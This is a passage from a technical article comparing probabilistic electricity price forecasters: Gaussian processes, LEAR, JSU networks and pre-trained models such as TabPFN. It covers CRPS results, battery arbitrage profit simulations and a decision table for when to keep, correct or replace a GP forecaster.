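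The researchers' models had no forecasts of the next day's wind or demand, which makes the comparison less relevant to day-ahead trading, where the wind forecast is one of the most useful inputs. When the researchers added wind and demand as inputs, they used the values from the same hour a week earlier. The small network's CRPS still improved slightly, to 15.98 without the neighbouring zones, while Moirai's rose from 14.2 to over 18. The researchers treat differences below about 0.5 as ties.

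*Foundation models for electricity price forecasting and battery arbitrage* provides the strongest evidence for pre-trained models. Lipiecki and Weron tested nine of these models zero-shot on German, Polish and Spanish prices from 2021 to 2025 and compared them with LEAR plus conformal prediction and with a JSU neural network. The table gives the CRPS in €/MWh for some of the models.

| Model | Germany | Poland | Spain |
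|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | 9.15 | 9.61 | 8.15 |
| TabPFN-2 | 9.55 | 9.90 | 8.29 |
| JSU neural network | 10.70 | 10.96 | 9.30 |
| Chronos-2 | 11.80 | 10.74 | 9.46 |
| LEAR with conformal prediction | 12.23 | 11.44 | 10.06 |
| Moirai-2 | 16.20 | 13.37 | 11.33 |

TabPFN-3 had a CRPS 12% to 14% lower than the JSU network's, and the difference was significant in every market. The JSU network was tuned with 2,000 trial configurations a year and retrained daily, whereas TabPFN needed no training on prices. The models made for time series did worse than TabPFN-3. Chronos-2 was significantly better than the JSU network only in Poland, and Moirai-2, which accepts only past prices as input, was the worst in the table.

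Unlike the others, TabPFN is designed for tables of data. Its developer, Prior Labs, trained it only on artificial data sets, so it cannot have learned the test prices in advance. For each hour of the day, it takes the inputs and prices from the last 1,449 days, along with tomorrow's inputs, and returns a probability for each of many narrow price ranges. This resembles conditioning a GP, since both methods start from assumptions about how data arise and turn past examples directly into a distribution. But TabPFN's distribution can be skewed or have two peaks.

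None of these studies includes a GP, but the German results of Das and colleagues allow a rough comparison. The GP's mean absolute errors for 2021, 2022 and 2023 add up to about €57. TabPFN-3's error averaged €12.59 over the five years from 2021 to 2025, which adds up to €63. TabPFN-3 must therefore have had a lower average error than the GP over the first three years, because otherwise its errors in 2024 and 2025 would have averaged less than €3, which is not credible.

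By the same arithmetic, Lipiecki and Weron's LEAR was much better than the LEAR that the GP beat. Theirs averages forecasts from four training windows and applies the asinh transformation. The GP also had only one year of data per forecast and no fuel prices, so a GP with more data and better inputs would narrow the gap. Conditioning an exact GP on 1,449 days takes a laptop less than a second, so adding one to such a comparison would be easy.

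### Whether better scores earned more

Better scores have so far brought battery owners fairly small gains. Lipiecki and Weron simulated trading with a 1 MWh battery, allowing one purchase and one sale a day. In one strategy, both orders were placed without price limits whenever the median forecasts implied a profit. In another, the buy order was limited at the 75% quantile and the sell order at the 25% quantile, and the trade went ahead only if the market met both limits. The table gives total profits in Germany over the five years.

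| Model | CRPS | Profit without limits | Profit with limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | 9.15 | €131,919 | €80,768 |
| JSU neural network | 10.70 | €130,434 | €86,123 |
| LEAR with conformal prediction | 12.23 | €128,843 | €74,324 |
| Moirai-2 | 16.20 | €121,823 | €72,350 |
| Perfect knowledge of prices | 0 | €143,474 | |

Moirai-2's CRPS was 77% higher than TabPFN-3's, but it earned only 8% less without limits. The strategy without limits uses only the median forecasts, mainly how they rank the hours, so the intervals don't affect its profit. With limits, the intervals do affect profit, and the JSU network overtook TabPFN-3 in profit. This doesn't show that the network's intervals were better, because Hirsch and Ziel proved that distorted forecasts can raise the profits of such strategies.

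Hirsch and Ziel also ran their own simulations with German prices. When they ran the battery to maximise expected profit, the models with the best scores earned the most. They then ran it to maximise the average profit on its worst days. LEAR with resampled past errors earned the most at the two more cautious settings, although its CRPS was 13.5, against 10.8 for the best models.

The reason was probably that LEAR understated the risk, which led to more risk-taking. Each model gives a profit that the battery should fall short of on only 10% of days. With LEAR, it fell short on about 32%. With a version of LEAR that has jointly normal errors, the closest in form to a GP's forecast, it fell short on 22% to 23%. With the best models, which forecast a full distribution for each hour and the dependence between hours, it fell short on 16% to 19%. Without the dependence, the same models gave 22%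 to 25%, but their CRPS was identical because it scores each hour separately.

An owner who only wants the highest average profit can therefore do well with a mediocre forecast distribution, but one with a limit on losses cannot judge a model by the profits it earned, and neither can a lender who relies on that limit.

### Keep, correct or replace

The grouped standardised errors used to decide how to change the GP can also help decide between correcting its intervals and using another forecaster. If the intervals miss too many prices in every group, and by similar amounts, a conformal correction should fix most of the problem. Das and colleagues' GP, whose intervals were much too narrow, is a likely candidate for this correction once they have checked its variance for the missing noise term. If coverage is good at low load and poor at high load, a single correction for all hours will widen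 the low-load intervals unnecessarily. The forecaster then needs noise that varies with load or a second model for hours when supply is tight.

The thresholds in the table are judgements based on the studies above, not rules that anyone has tested.

| Situation | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Only a few weeks of comparable prices, for example after a rule change | Keep the GP, with priors on its hyperparameters | There are too few errors to correct it and too few examples to train a forest or QRA |
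| Two months or more of errors on new days, with similar undercoverage in all groups of hours | Correct the GP with a rolling conformal window | The error is in the overall width |
| A year or more of data, and spikes in 1% to 2% of hours that the GP misses | Combine the GP with a quantile forest through QRA | The forest retains past spikes, and QRA learns where to trust it |
| Enough negative prices to learn from, but the forecast exaggerates their size | Recalibrate within price ranges | The frequency is right and the shape is wrong |
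| Several years of prices with forecasts of demand and wind | Replace the GP with TabPFN or a JSU network, and keep it as a benchmark | Both beat LEAR over five years in three markets, except for the JSU network's point forecasts in Poland |
| A battery schedule fixed in advance for expected profit | Keep the GP if it orders the hours well | Expected prices are enough |
| A battery with a limit on losses | Keep a joint GP, scale its covariances and check how often losses exceed the limit | Separate quantiles leave out the dependence between hours |
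| A retailer exposed to evening prices | Choose by the pinball loss at the 95% and 99% quantiles | A good average CRPS can hide missed spikes |

The choice of forecaster can also depend on cost and licensing. TabPFN-3 is not free for commercial use, but TabPFN-2 is, and its CRPS was only 2% to 4% higher than TabPFN-3's.

All these studies forecast the next day, so the table is less reliable at longer horizons. Week-ahead forecasts need a separate conformal correction calculated from week-ahead errors. Sixty days contain only eight full weeks that do not overlap, so this correction would rest on very few independent errors. Several months ahead, the general price level matters more than how prices vary within the day. A GP that returns to an old average then needs fuel prices or a new mean before correcting the width of its intervals helps.
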